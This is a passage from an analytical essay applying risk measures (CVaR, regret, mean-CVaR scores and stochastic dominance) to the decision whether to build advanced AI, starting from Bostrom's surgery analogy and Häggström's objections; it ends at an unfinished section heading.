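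Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Because of this restriction, his model treats extinction as a loss of 40 years of life for the average person, the same as an ordinary death, and adds nothing for the end of humanity.

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the restriction in *Full speed ahead!* and finds it strange from someone whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who could live in the future. He also objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore their preferences, such as the wish many people have for humanity to continue after their own deaths. He thinks that if people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

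Consent is another weakness of the surgery comparison. A heart patient agrees to the operation. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. This objection holds even if the life-expectancy arithmetic is right, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good.

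Other critics focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his go/no-go model could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the critics argued that the first is even worse because it would probably leave no one to rebuild.

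CVaR differs between the two kinds of deal when it is applied to humanity as a whole. Counting only deaths, if 2% of people are certain to die, the average share of humanity lost in the worst 5% of cases is 2%. If there is a 2% chance that everyone dies, that average is 40%. The expected number of deaths and each person's own risk are the same under both deals. Anyone who thinks losing everyone at once is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths therefore has a reason to look at the tail for humanity, which a model of individual life expectancy cannot capture.

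The critics raised two more points that affect the tail. First, death is the worst outcome in the model, but a misaligned AI, or a small group that controlled an aligned one, could leave people in conditions worse than death, which would put the worst outcome below zero years of life. Second, medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, which would improve the baseline. Bostrom models a sharp fall in ordinary mortality and finds that it favors longer waits, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is.

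Bostrom addresses some of this. He limits the paper to existing people, as its subtitle states, leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Later models in the paper add discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, which make the recommendations more cautious but do not overturn them. He has also told critics that the 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view, worth working out separately.

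Häggström considers such disclaimers a way to advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when someone objects. The charge has some merit, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count. Still, the argument is useful because it establishes that if someone cares only about the lifespans of people now alive, they should not treat a world without AI as safe.

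### What counts as the catastrophe

Much of this dispute comes down to which losses go into r.

If the catastrophe is the death of the people now alive, from any cause within the next century, r is close to 100%, so catastrophe fills the whole tail without AI. AI scores better on the tail measure if its own risk is below 5% and ties if it is higher, so a pure tail rule never rejects AI. But this definition of catastrophe treats a death in 40 years as being as bad as a death tomorrow, which is hard to accept. Measuring years of life, as Bostrom does, restores the difference.

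If only extinction counts and ordinary deaths don't, r drops to a few percent, or whatever the published estimates support. The surgery comparison is then much weaker for a pure tail rule, because the patient is humanity, which doesn't have a fatal illness in the way that each person does. Better medicine still counts, but only as part of the benefit B, and under a pure tail rule no benefit can justify AI when p is at least 5% and r is below 5%.

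Counting future generations makes L very large, because extinction also prevents every life that would have followed. Unless AI would improve the long-run future by a comparable amount, B/L shrinks toward zero, and the condition B/L > (p − r)/(α − p) fails for almost any p above r. If p is below r, advanced AI is still the better choice, however large L is. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI raises or lowers the total risk of extinction. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* for a similar conclusion based on expected value, that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

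Future generations lose little from a long delay if safety improves in the meantime, but a permanent refusal exposes them to the other dangers for as long as humanity lasts and deprives them of whatever AI would have added to their lives.

### Counting missed benefits as losses

So far, a world without AI has scored zero when nothing goes wrong, no matter how much good AI would have done. Another approach scores each choice by its *regret*, which is how far its result falls short of the best result any available choice would have given in the same circumstances.

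This example returns to a safe baseline, with two possible states of the world. In one, which has probability p, AI would cause the catastrophe, so building it has a regret of L and stopping has none. In the other, AI would succeed, so building it has no regret and stopping has a regret of B. Regret is a loss, so larger values are worse, and its CVaR is the average of the largest 5%.

For building AI, the CVaR of regret is pL/α when p is below α, and L when p is α or more. For stopping, it is B as long as the chance of success is at least 5%, because missed successes then fill the whole tail. AI is the better choice when

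pL/α < B if p is below α, and

L < B if p is between α and 1 − α.

The table compares the benefit that each rule requires, as a multiple of the loss.

| Chance of catastrophe | CVaR of net outcomes | CVaR of regret | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 4% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 10% | never accepted | 1 | 0.11 |
| 60% | never accepted | 1 | 1.5 |
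| 90% | never accepted | 1 | 9 |

Using regret doesn't change a rule based on the mean. Average regret is pL for building AI and (1 − p)B for stopping, so comparing them gives the expected-value condition again. Using regret does change CVaR, because each choice now has its own tail. Regret is highest for building AI when it causes a catastrophe, and for stopping when AI would have succeeded.

The resulting rule is stricter than expected value at low risks of catastrophe. At high risks it is looser, which is a flaw in a measure that people adopt out of caution. At a 90% chance of catastrophe, it permits AI if the benefit is slightly more than the loss, while expected value requires a benefit nine times the loss. Each choice's worst regret fills its entire tail at that point, so the rule depends only on the sizes of the two regrets and not on their probabilities. Even at 98%, when missed successes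 no longer fill the tail, the required benefit is only 2.5 times the loss, compared with 49 times under expected value.

Regret can also account for a risky baseline, in which a catastrophe could happen without AI. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe and a separate 1% chance that it would prevent one. In the second case, stopping has a regret of B + L, because the world suffers the catastrophe and misses the benefit. The CVaR of regret rises to B + 0.2L for stopping and stays at 0.4L for building, so the benefit needed to favor building falls from 0.4L to 0.2L.

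A further problem is that regret depends on which options are on the list, so adding an option that nobody should adopt can change the choice between the others. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the loss is 100 and the benefit is 90. The CVaR of regret is 100 for building AI and 90 for stopping, so the rule favors stopping. Now suppose the list also includes a reckless project worth 150 in the good state and −1,000 in the bad one. The rule would never choose this project, because its CVaR of regret is 1,000. But stopping now falls 150 short of the best result in the good state, so its CVaR of regret rises from 90 to 150. The figure for building AI is still 100, so the rule now favors building.

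Many people would reject the approach even without these technical problems, because they don't consider a missed gain a harm. Forgoing AI leaves people as they are, nobody has a claim to a technology that doesn't exist, and killing someone is usually worse than failing to save them. The approach also makes the result depend on speculation again. Multiplying the imagined benefit by 1,000 multiplies the regret of stopping by 1,000, so whoever promises the largest benefits from AI has the most influence over the result.

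The reply is that "as they are" includes dying of diseases that AI might have cured. If a treatment arrives too late for someone with cancer because a government stopped the research, that is a loss in the sense that matters most to the patient. The reply is strong for deaths and serious illness but much weaker for missed luxuries or pleasures that nobody has yet imagined. One could therefore count only preventable deaths in the regret of stopping, which would also limit how far a speculative promise could raise B. This would not settle whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

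### Scoring gains and losses separately

Missed gains can also have their own measure. In *Two Types of Risk*, Filar and Kang start from farming, where too little and too much rain are both dangerous, and apply the idea to investment. They call the danger that "the loss is too big" Type I risk and the danger that "the gain is too small" Type II risk.

Their method splits each outcome into a loss and a gain, one of which is always zero. CVaR measures the losses. A second measure, *conditional value-of-gain*, averages the lowest share of the gains, counting every loss as a gain of zero. An investor can minimize CVaR while requiring a minimum conditional value-of-gain, or maximize conditional value-of-gain while limiting CVaR.

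The CVaR of losses alone is the harms-only measure that rejects every path with any risk of catastrophe. Requiring a minimum gain prevents this. We can average the lowest half of the gains for the four invented options from the earlier comparison.

| Option | CVaR of losses (worst 5%) | Average of the lowest half of gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced AI | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 2 | 29.9 |
| Ambitious | 20 | 49 |
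| Headlong | 100 | 800 |

A required gain of 25 rules out having no advanced AI, and the cautious path has the smallest tail loss of the remaining options. If the constraint is instead a maximum tail loss of 20, the ambitious path has the largest gain of the options within that limit.

Using the low end of the gains matters because averaging the best 5% of outcomes would give the full benefit B for any chance of catastrophe up to 95%. A long shot would then score as high as a near-certain success. The average over the lowest half falls as catastrophe becomes more likely, and it reaches zero when the chance is 50%.

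Ideally, one option would have the smallest tail loss and the largest gain. Filar and Kang found that this is hard when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for AI. Someone still has to decide how much gain to require or how much loss to allow, and the measures do not determine either number.

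## How do mean-CVaR objectives bring the benefits back in?

A mean-CVaR objective combines the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst ones, so larger benefits raise the score again. The *mean-CVaR score* of a choice is

score = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR

The *tail weight*, λ, ranges from 0, where the score is the expected value, to 1, where it is the pure tail rule. For any λ in this range, the score never ranks a choice above one that second-order stochastically dominates it. This follows from what Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved about CVaR.

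The AI path with five outcomes had a mean of 13.6 and a CVaR of −33. At λ = 0.5 its score is −9.7, so it ranks below the world as it is, which scores 0. Multiplying the best outcome by 1,000 did not change CVaR, but it raises this score to about 4,985. The path would break even with a much smaller improvement, if transformative benefits were worth 147 instead of 50. It would also break even with the original benefits if λ fell to about 0.29.

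The path's average result is still 13.6, so its score of −9.7 is not a forecast. GAMSPy's *Risk Aversion (CVaR)*, a documentation page for a tool that plans decisions in stages, applies the same formula to an example in which the tail is the costliest quarter of cases. The lower bound on the objective is 112.30 with no tail weight, 399.17 at a weight of 0.5 and 916.67 at a weight of 1. The page similarly warns users not to compare the last two bounds with the first, because they measure a deliberately more pessimistic objective.

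### The score as a change of weights

Each unit of probability in the tail counts twice, once in the mean and once in CVaR. Through the mean it counts 1 − λ. Through CVaR it counts λ/α, because CVaR divides by α. The total is

k = (1 − λ) + λ/α

Outcomes above the tail affect the score only through the mean, so the score weights their probability by 1 − λ. A catastrophe less likely than α lies entirely inside the tail, so the score multiplies its probability by k, the *catastrophe multiplier*. When α is 5% and λ is 0.5, k is 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5, while the weight above the tail is 0.5.

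For the path with five outcomes, the new weights are:

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight in the score | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | −100 | 1% | 10.5% | −10.5 |
| Serious harm, later repaired | −20 | 3% | 31.5% | −6.3 |
| Disruption with little gain | −5 | 16% | 18% | −0.9 |
| Solid benefits | 10 | 60% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Transformative benefits | 50 | 20% | 10% | 5.0 |

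The weights still add up to 100%, and the last column adds up to −9.7. The disruption straddles the cutoff, so one percentage point of its probability is multiplied by 10.5 and the other fifteen by 0.5.

Economists knew this kind of reweighting before CVaR became popular. Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, call a measure pessimistic if its weights fall from the worst outcome to the best. Because the mean is CVaR at a tail level of 100%, a mean-CVaR score is a weighted average of two CVaRs. Its weights drop once, at the edge of the tail, as CVaR's do, but they stay above zero.

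They admit that there is something "mildly schizophrenic" about accepting a set of probabilities and then distorting them. They answer that the distortion describes how people choose under risk, not necessarily what they believe. Someone who gives the catastrophe a weight of 10.5% can still believe its probability is 1%.

Bassett and colleagues also tested what the mean adds. They invented two pairs of investments. The two investments in each pair had the same mean and variance, but one did better at both ends of its distribution. The researchers first minimized variance while requiring an average return of 7%. The resulting portfolio split its money almost evenly within each pair, because the two investments had the same mean and variance. They then maximized the mean while holding CVaR, at a tail level of 10%, equal to that of the first portfolio. The better investment in the riskier pair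 went from 25% of the money to 53%, and the average return rose by 0.68 percentage points. Maximizing the mean gave credit for good results that had counted as risk when minimizing variance.

### What happens to a catastrophe risk

In the two-outcome model, with a catastrophe worth −L and a benefit worth B, a chance of catastrophe p below α gets a weight of kp, and success gets the rest:

score = −kpL + (1 − kp)B

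If p is α or more, the catastrophe fills the tail. A share α of its probability then counts k times, and the remaining p − α counts 1 − λ. These add up to λ + (1 − λ)p, and the score becomes

score = −[λ + (1 − λ)p]L + (1 − λ)(1 − p)B

Either way, the score equals an expected value calculated with a larger chance of catastrophe. If q is that effective chance, AI beats a safe baseline when B/L is greater than q/(1 − q). At α = 5% and λ = 0.5, a 2% chance of catastrophe counts as 21%, so the benefit must exceed 0.27 times the loss. A 10% chance counts as 55%, so the benefit must exceed 1.22 times the loss.

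The table gives the required benefit as a multiple of the loss, with α at 5% throughout.

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 0 (mean only) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 (CVaR only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 10 | never accepted |
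| 90% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 99 | never accepted |

The last column differs in kind from the others, because for any λ below 1, any risk short of certainty can be justified by a large enough benefit. This removes the pure tail rule's absolute veto, but also the protection it gave people who want some risks ruled out whatever the promised benefit. At λ = 0.5, for example, a promised benefit of twenty times the loss would justify a 90% chance of catastrophe.

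The required benefit also no longer jumps sharply when the risk reaches 5%. At λ = 0.5, it rises from 0.72 times the loss at a 4% risk to 1.1 times at 5%, and reaches only 4 times at 60%.

Adding the mean makes saturation less of a problem, because the mean still changes when CVaR no longer does. The safety work that cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 10% left CVaR unchanged, but it raises the mean-CVaR score by 60 points at λ = 0.5. The mean also breaks ties between paths with identical tails. For any λ below 1, the path whose large benefit was worth either 10 or 10,000 scores higher when the benefit is worth 10,000.

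A milder distortion remains, because at λ = 0.5 removing a percentage point of risk counts as 10.5 points if the risk is below 5% and as half a point if it is above. Suppose a funder can pay for safety work on one of two separate projects, both with L at 100 and B at 50. Work on the first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 3% and raise that project's score by 15.75. Work on the second would cut the chance from 30% to 15% but raise its score by only 11.25. The funder would choose the first project if they went by the gain in score, although work on the second removes fifteen times as much risk.

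The multiplier also magnifies errors in the estimate. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 4%, a project with the same stakes scores 34 on the first estimate and −13 on the second, while the mean stays well above zero on both. In *Robust bi-objective mean-CVaR portfolio selection*, Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and Molho (2026) handle conflicting estimates in energy investments by taking the worst plausible mean and the worst plausible CVaR before weighting them, which here gives −13. This is cautious, but it lets the most pessimistic expert determine a score that already gives extra weight to the tail.

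### Limits, targets and weighted sums

Krokhmal and colleagues studied three ways to combine the mean with CVaR: maximizing the mean subject to a tail limit, maximizing CVaR subject to a required mean, and maximizing a weighted sum of the two. The tail limit comes closest to ordinary regulation. Bassett and colleagues observe that it works like a constraint that a regulator imposes on someone who otherwise cares only about the mean.

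Limits can also apply at several tail levels at once. Krokhmal and colleagues used this approach to shape the whole distribution of gains and losses. The 5% chance of −33 and the 1% chance of −165 have the same CVaR at the 5% level. At the 1% level, their CVaRs are −33 and −165, so adding a limit of −100 there would exclude the second.

The *shadow price* of the limit links the three forms. It is how much the best available mean would rise for each point the limit was loosened. A mean-CVaR score builds in a similar trade-off, accepting a path whose CVaR is one point lower if its mean is higher by more than λ/(1 − λ). When the shadow price equals λ/(1 − λ), the limit and the weighted sum can select the same path.

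Suppose a government can choose from a smooth range of AI paths, and the best mean available at a CVaR of −d is 6√d. Tolerating more tail loss allows a higher mean, but with diminishing returns.

| Tail limit | Best mean | Shadow price | Matching λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| −9 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −36 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

With a limit of −9, the government picks the path with a mean of 18. It would pick the same path if it required a mean of 18 and maximized CVaR, or if it maximized the score at λ = 0.5. At that weight the path scores 4.5, while the paths with CVaRs of −4 and −16 both score 4.

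The shadow price is how much average benefit a limit gives up for each point of protection in the tail. A regulator who sets the limit at −4 has in effect chosen a tail weight of 0.6, perhaps without meaning to. If the shadow price were 1,000, each point of protection would mean giving up 1,000 points of average benefit, and the regulator might want to reconsider the limit. The shadow price is zero if the limit doesn't rule out the option the regulator would have chosen without it.

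Some problems with a CVaR limit have no penalty weight that gives the penalized version the same best value. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) proves that such a weight exists for a class of investment problems, provided that at least one strategy meets the limit with room to spare and some technical assumptions hold.

According to Hitaj and colleagues, any choice that maximizes a weighted sum of mean and CVaR is at least weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR. The reverse, that every efficient choice maximizes the sum for some λ, requires convexity. Roughly, for any two available options, the options between them must also be available and must do at least as well on each measure as the corresponding average of the two. Investors usually meet this condition because they can split their money between two funds, but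 a government choosing among a few AI policies may not meet it.

### A path that no tail weight selects

Suppose there are only three paths, and nothing in between.

| Path | Mean | CVaR | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 3 | −6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Fast | 10 | −12 | 5.6 | 1.2 | −1 |

The cautious path scores 3 − 9λ and the fast path scores 10 − 22λ. The cautious path beats stopping only if λ is below one-third, and it beats the fast path only if λ is above about 0.54, so no λ makes it the best of the three. As λ rises, the best choice switches from the fast path to stopping at about 0.45, where the cautious path scores more than a point below both.

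Maximizing the mean under a tail limit of −8 selects the cautious path, because the limit excludes the fast path and the cautious path has the higher mean of the two that remain. Maximizing CVaR while requiring a mean of at least 2 also selects it. Someone who sees only the results of the weighted sum could conclude that the cautious path is a bad option, although no other path beats it on both measures.

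This is because the weighted sum compares the cautious path with a compromise that isn't available. The midpoint between the figures for stop and fast is a mean of 5 and a CVaR of −6. The cautious path has the same CVaR but a mean of only 3. A government could try to create the compromise by tossing a coin between stopping and going fast, though few people would accept that as AI policy. The coin toss would have a mean of 5, but its CVaR would be −6 at best, and lower if the fast path had any chance of a net loss outside its worst 5%.

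Whether this counts against the weighted sum depends on how someone trades the tail against the mean. A constant λ implies a constant rate of exchange. Someone who would always give up 0.83 points of mean to gain a point of CVaR has a λ of about 0.45 and has no reason to want the cautious path, which gains only half a point of mean for each point of CVaR it gives up. But many people would accept a small tail loss in return for modest benefits and demand far more in return for a large one. A fixed λ can't represent that attitude. A tail limit represents an extreme version of it, in which tail losses don't matter up to the limit and are forbidden beyond it. The limit would rule out a path with a mean of 1,000 and a CVaR of −8.1.

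The same thing happens with the four options compared earlier under different rules. A tail limit of zero selected the ambitious path, which has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a mean of 48.5, but no tail weight λ selects it. When λ is below about 0.87, the weighted sum picks the headlong path because its mean is 890, even though it is the most dangerous option, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A tail weight of 0.85 sounds very cautious but still falls in this range. Above 0.87, the weighted sum picks the path with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

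### All-or-nothing answers

Adding intermediate options doesn't necessarily lead to an intermediate choice. Suppose the fast path can run at any scale s from 0 to 1. For example, s could be the share of a country's power grid that an AI system controls, with benefits and damage both proportional to that share. CVaR scales in proportion too, because doubling every outcome doubles the average of the worst ones. The mean is then 10s, CVaR is −12s, and

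score = s × (10 − 22λ)

The best scale is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. At λ = 0.44 the government should hand over the whole grid, and at λ = 0.46 none of it. All scales tie at the break-even weight, but no weight makes a partial scale strictly best.

Brandtner (2013), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems*, found this pattern for CVaR and a broader family of measures that average the outcomes with more weight on the worse ones. When a risk-free asset exists, splitting money between that asset and the risky ones is never the best choice for an investor who maximizes such an objective. Without a risk-free asset, the investor diversifies only to a limited extent. Mean-variance analysis can favor an intermediate scale because variance grows with the square of the scale. For example, if the score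 at scale s is 10s − 8s², it peaks at s = 0.625.

*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) helps explain the result. Expected utility theory requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when the probabilities of each are mixed in the same proportion with those of a third. Yaari replaced this with a requirement about mixing the payments. The mean-CVaR score meets this requirement when one option is a safe payment. If a gamble scores better than the safe payment, mixing in some of the safe payment makes the score worse.

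Adding CVaR to the mean can encourage the diversification that Markowitz wanted, since one project's bad cases may not coincide with another's. But when the choice is between one risky project and a safe alternative, the combined score favors putting everything into one or the other, just as the mean alone does.

If larger scales are possible, the objective can favor expanding without limit, which is worse than an all-or-nothing answer. The ambitious path has a mean of 48.5 and a CVaR of +20. At ten times the scale, its mean would be 485 and its CVaR +200, but it would have a 1% chance of −1,000. A tail limit of zero would allow that expansion and any larger one. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) studies this situation in financial markets, where there may be no efficient portfolio because scaling up always gives a better one.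 Herdegen and Khan prove that risk measures that scale in proportion to the position can't rule this out unless they are as conservative as looking only at the worst case.

The problem can arise at realistic tail levels. Herdegen and Khan calculate that if returns follow a normal distribution and the best available portfolio has an expected excess return of 2.5 times its standard deviation, a CVaR limit stops restraining investors once α reaches about 1.6%, which is below the 2.5% used in the Basel III banking rules. Making an AI project larger can't make extinction any worse, so this unlimited growth is a concern mainly for projects whose possible damage increases with their size.

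A tail limit does make an intermediate scale possible again when CVaR is negative. With a limit of −8, the fast path can run at two-thirds of full scale, which gives a mean of 6.7.

Diminishing benefits can have the same effect without a limit. If a project has a 10% chance of losing 100s, then at λ = 0.5 the loss gets a weight of 55% and the benefit 45%. With a benefit of 200s, the score is 35s, which is highest at full scale. With a benefit of 200√s, which is the same at full scale but has diminishing returns, the score peaks at about two-thirds of full scale.

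Another approach is to change the risk measure so that risk grows faster than scale. Brandtner, Kürsten and Rischau (2018), in *Entropic risk measures and their comparative statics in portfolio selection*, compared two related measures, one that grows in proportion to scale and one that doesn't. Under the first, investors chose either a risky asset or a safe one, while under the second they held some of each. Neither measure is a clear improvement on CVaR. Under both, investors with a higher risk-aversion setting sometimes put more into the riskier of two assets. Adding an unrelated background risk, which one would expect to make investors more careful, led them to take more risk under the first measure and made no difference under the second.

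For extinction, it is natural to assume that the damage stays fixed and its probability rises with scale. Suppose the loss is always 100, its probability at scale s is 0.04s, where s = 1 is full scale, and the benefit if there is no catastrophe is 50s. At λ = 0.5 the effective probability of catastrophe is 0.42s, so the score is 8s − 21s². The score peaks at 19% of full scale and falls to −13 at full scale.

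But this works only while the risk stays below the tail level. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% at full scale and the benefit is 200s. The chance passes 5% at a quarter of full scale, and from there each extra percentage point of risk counts as only half a point. The score is negative up to about 65% of full scale and then rises to +20 at full scale. A government that followed this score would reject a small program with a 4% chance of catastrophe and approve a large one with a 20% chance. Any tail limit above −100 would exclude the large program, and the best remaining choice would be to stop.

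## Which ways of weighting mean and tail are inconsistent?

A score is inconsistent if it can rank one path below another that everyone, or at least everyone who dislikes risk, would consider no better. The mean-CVaR score never does this for a tail weight from 0 to 1, although at exactly 0 or 1 it can tie a better path with a worse one. Subtracting variance from the mean is inconsistent, and so is subtracting too large a penalty based on CVaR. A stricter standard, designed with bank regulators in mind, rules out counting the mean at all.

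### Two kinds of dominance

One path has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its chance of ending at or below any given level is never greater, and is smaller for at least one level. Everyone who prefers more to less would rank the dominating path at least as high, whether they dislike risk or enjoy it. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among those who dislike risk, so it can rank more pairs of paths. It compares average shortfalls instead of chances, and the dominating path's average shortfall is no greater than the other's for any target.

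In the next table, each path has four equally likely outcomes. The last four columns show the average of the worst quarter of those outcomes, the worst half, the worst three quarters, and all four.

| Path | Outcomes | Worst quarter | Worst half | Worst three-quarters | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | −10, 0, 10, 20 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Richer | −10, 0, 10, 30 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 7.5 |
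| Steadier | −6, 0, 10, 16 | −6 | −3 | 1.3 | 5 |

The richer path first-order dominates the plain one because its best outcome is better and its other outcomes are the same. The steadier path doesn't, because it gives up the chance of 20. But it second-order dominates the plain path, because it moves four points from the best outcome to the worst without changing the mean. Neither the richer nor the steadier path dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding whether four more points in the worst quarter are worth fourteen fewer in the best.

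### Why subtracting variance fails

Suppose someone offers a free coin flip that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 4, so mean minus variance is −2. A sure zero scores 0, so the rule ranks it above the coin flip, even though the flip never pays less than zero and sometimes pays more.

A smaller gift can score higher. A flip for 2 scores 0, and a flip for 1 scores 0.25. Putting less weight on variance only moves the problem to larger gifts. A score that subtracts a tenth of the variance still ranks any flip for more than 20 below getting nothing.

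Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska (2004), in *On Mean-Risk Models Consistent with Stochastic Dominance*, compare a portfolio that returns 3% or 5% with equal probability with one that returns 1% for certain. Nobody should want the second, but Markowitz's mean-variance model still counts it as efficient because it has no variance.

For ordinary shares this may not matter much. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) cites a 1972 comparison by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 portfolios, which gave some support to the idea that the variance rule and second-order dominance make similar choices. The main difference was that the variance rule kept some portfolios with low risk and low returns that second-order dominance eliminated. The returns from AI could be far more lopsided. Even if the score subtracts only a hundredth of the variance, multiplying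 the best outcome of the earlier five-outcome path by 1,000 lowers the path's score from about 8.7 to about minus 4 million.

Penalizing only deviations below the mean fixes this if the penalty's weight is at most 1. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) proves that such penalties then respect second-order dominance. It also shows that the limit can't be raised, using what amounts to a free lottery ticket. Suppose the ticket has a 10% chance of paying 1. Its mean is 0.1, and its average shortfall below the mean is 0.09. At a weight of 1 the ticket scores 0.01, but at a weight of 1.2 it scores −0.008, which is worse than the score of 0 for having no ticket.

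### Why the mean-CVaR score passes

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's curves show that if one path dominates another, its tail average is at least as high at every tail level. CVaR and the mean are both tail averages, so the dominating path's mean-CVaR score is also at least as high for any λ from 0 to 1.

If λ is strictly between 0 and 1, a path with the best available score can be dominated only by another available path with the same mean and the same CVaR. The dominating path can't score lower, and no available path scores higher than the best, so the two scores are equal. Because both weights are positive and the dominating path is no worse on either measure, the scores can be equal only if both measures are equal. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that at least one best choice is undominated if the set of options is closed, bounded and convex. The same is true if the list of options is finite.

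At λ = 1 the mean has no weight, so this guarantee fails, and a pure tail rule could select the plain path instead of the richer one. At least one of the tied paths is still undominated, but the rule doesn't favor it over the others. The guarantee also fails at λ = 0, where the tail has no weight. The plain and steadier paths have the same mean, so an expected-value rule could select the plain one.

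Some ties remain even when both weights are positive. The earlier 5% chance of −33 and 1% chance of −165 have the same mean and the same CVaR, so they tie at every λ. The 5% chance of −33 has second-order dominance because its losses are less extreme. Variance fails as the main measure of risk but works well as a tie-breaker here, because when two paths have the same mean and one dominates the other, the dominating path has the smaller variance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) resolve such ties by choosing the option with the smallest standard deviation.

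### Penalties that are too large

People write the weight on the tail in two ways, and a number that is safe in one can be absurd in the other.

One way is to add a multiple of CVaR to the mean:

score = mean + w × CVaR

The weighted sum respects second-order dominance for any w ≥ 0, because both of its terms do. Dividing the sum by 1 + w gives the mean-CVaR score with λ = w/(1 + w), so w = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and w = 9 to λ = 0.9.

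The other way is to subtract a penalty based on the gap between the mean and CVaR:

score = mean − c × (mean − CVaR)

This equals (1 − c) × mean + c × CVaR, so c is the same as λ when it is at most 1. If c is greater than 1, the mean gets a negative weight, and larger benefits lower the score. At c = 1.5, the path with five outcomes scores −56.3. Multiplying its best outcome by 1,000 lowers the score to about −5,051, although no outcome has become worse. The coin flip for 4 has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 0, so it scores −1, and following the rule again means refusing the free gift.

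Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska give 1 as the limit for this penalty, which they call the conditional semideviation. The limit rises for some other penalties when all the distributions are symmetric, but it stays at 1 for this one. Someone who wants to be very cautious about AI might easily set a penalty weight of 2 or 10 without realizing that the score then counts benefits as harms.

### What aversion to concentrated risk implies

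Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, start from principles and ask which scores satisfy them, whereas the discussion so far has tested given scores. Their main principle, *concentration aversion*, concerns a stress event, such as a financial crisis with a 5% chance of happening. Two risks are concentrated if both have their worst results in that event. Concentration aversion requires that a score never rate two risks as better together when they are concentrated than when they aren't, if each risk's own odds are the same in both cases.

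The two AI deployments from earlier, each with a 4% chance of losing 100, had a joint CVaR of about −103 when they failed independently. If they always fail together, there is a 4% chance of losing 200, and CVaR is −160. The mean is −8 either way, so the independent pair ranks higher on any score that puts some weight on CVaR.

A score that satisfies concentration aversion must be a function of CVaR and the mean alone. Suppose the deployments still fail only in the stress event but not always together, so that there is a 3% chance of losing 200 and a 2% chance of losing 100. This pair is also concentrated. Neither concentrated arrangement can score higher than the other, so they must get the same score, and both do have a CVaR of −160. By repeating this kind of rearrangement, Han and colleagues prove that only the average inside the tail and the average outside it can affect the score. Knowing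 those two averages is equivalent to knowing CVaR and the mean.

Someone worried about extinction may reject the principle here. If losing 100 is a survivable disaster and losing 200 is the end of humanity, a 4% chance of losing 200 seems clearly worse than a 3% chance. A defender could reply that the values should already reflect this difference. But then two failures together would do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, and the principle wouldn't apply, because it is about risks that add up.

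Han and colleagues then add *monotonicity*, which means that a path with outcomes at least as good in every circumstance scores at least as high, and *translation invariance*, which means that adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the score by that amount. If a sure zero also scores zero, the score must have the form

score = mean − g(mean − CVaR)

Here g is a penalty that starts at zero, never falls as the gap grows, and never grows faster than the gap. The last condition follows from monotonicity and again limits the penalty's slope to at most 1. If g is a straight line with slope λ, the result is the mean-CVaR score.

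Other shapes of g can express attitudes that a fixed λ can't. In the earlier choice between stopping, a cautious path and a fast path, the cautious path didn't score highest at any tail weight. Suppose the penalty is zero until the gap reaches 10, then rises by one point for each further point of gap. The gaps are 0 for stopping, 9 for the cautious path and 22 for the fast path, so the scores are 0, 3 and −2. The cautious path now scores highest, and the score is still consistent with second-order dominance.

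### The gain that vanishes

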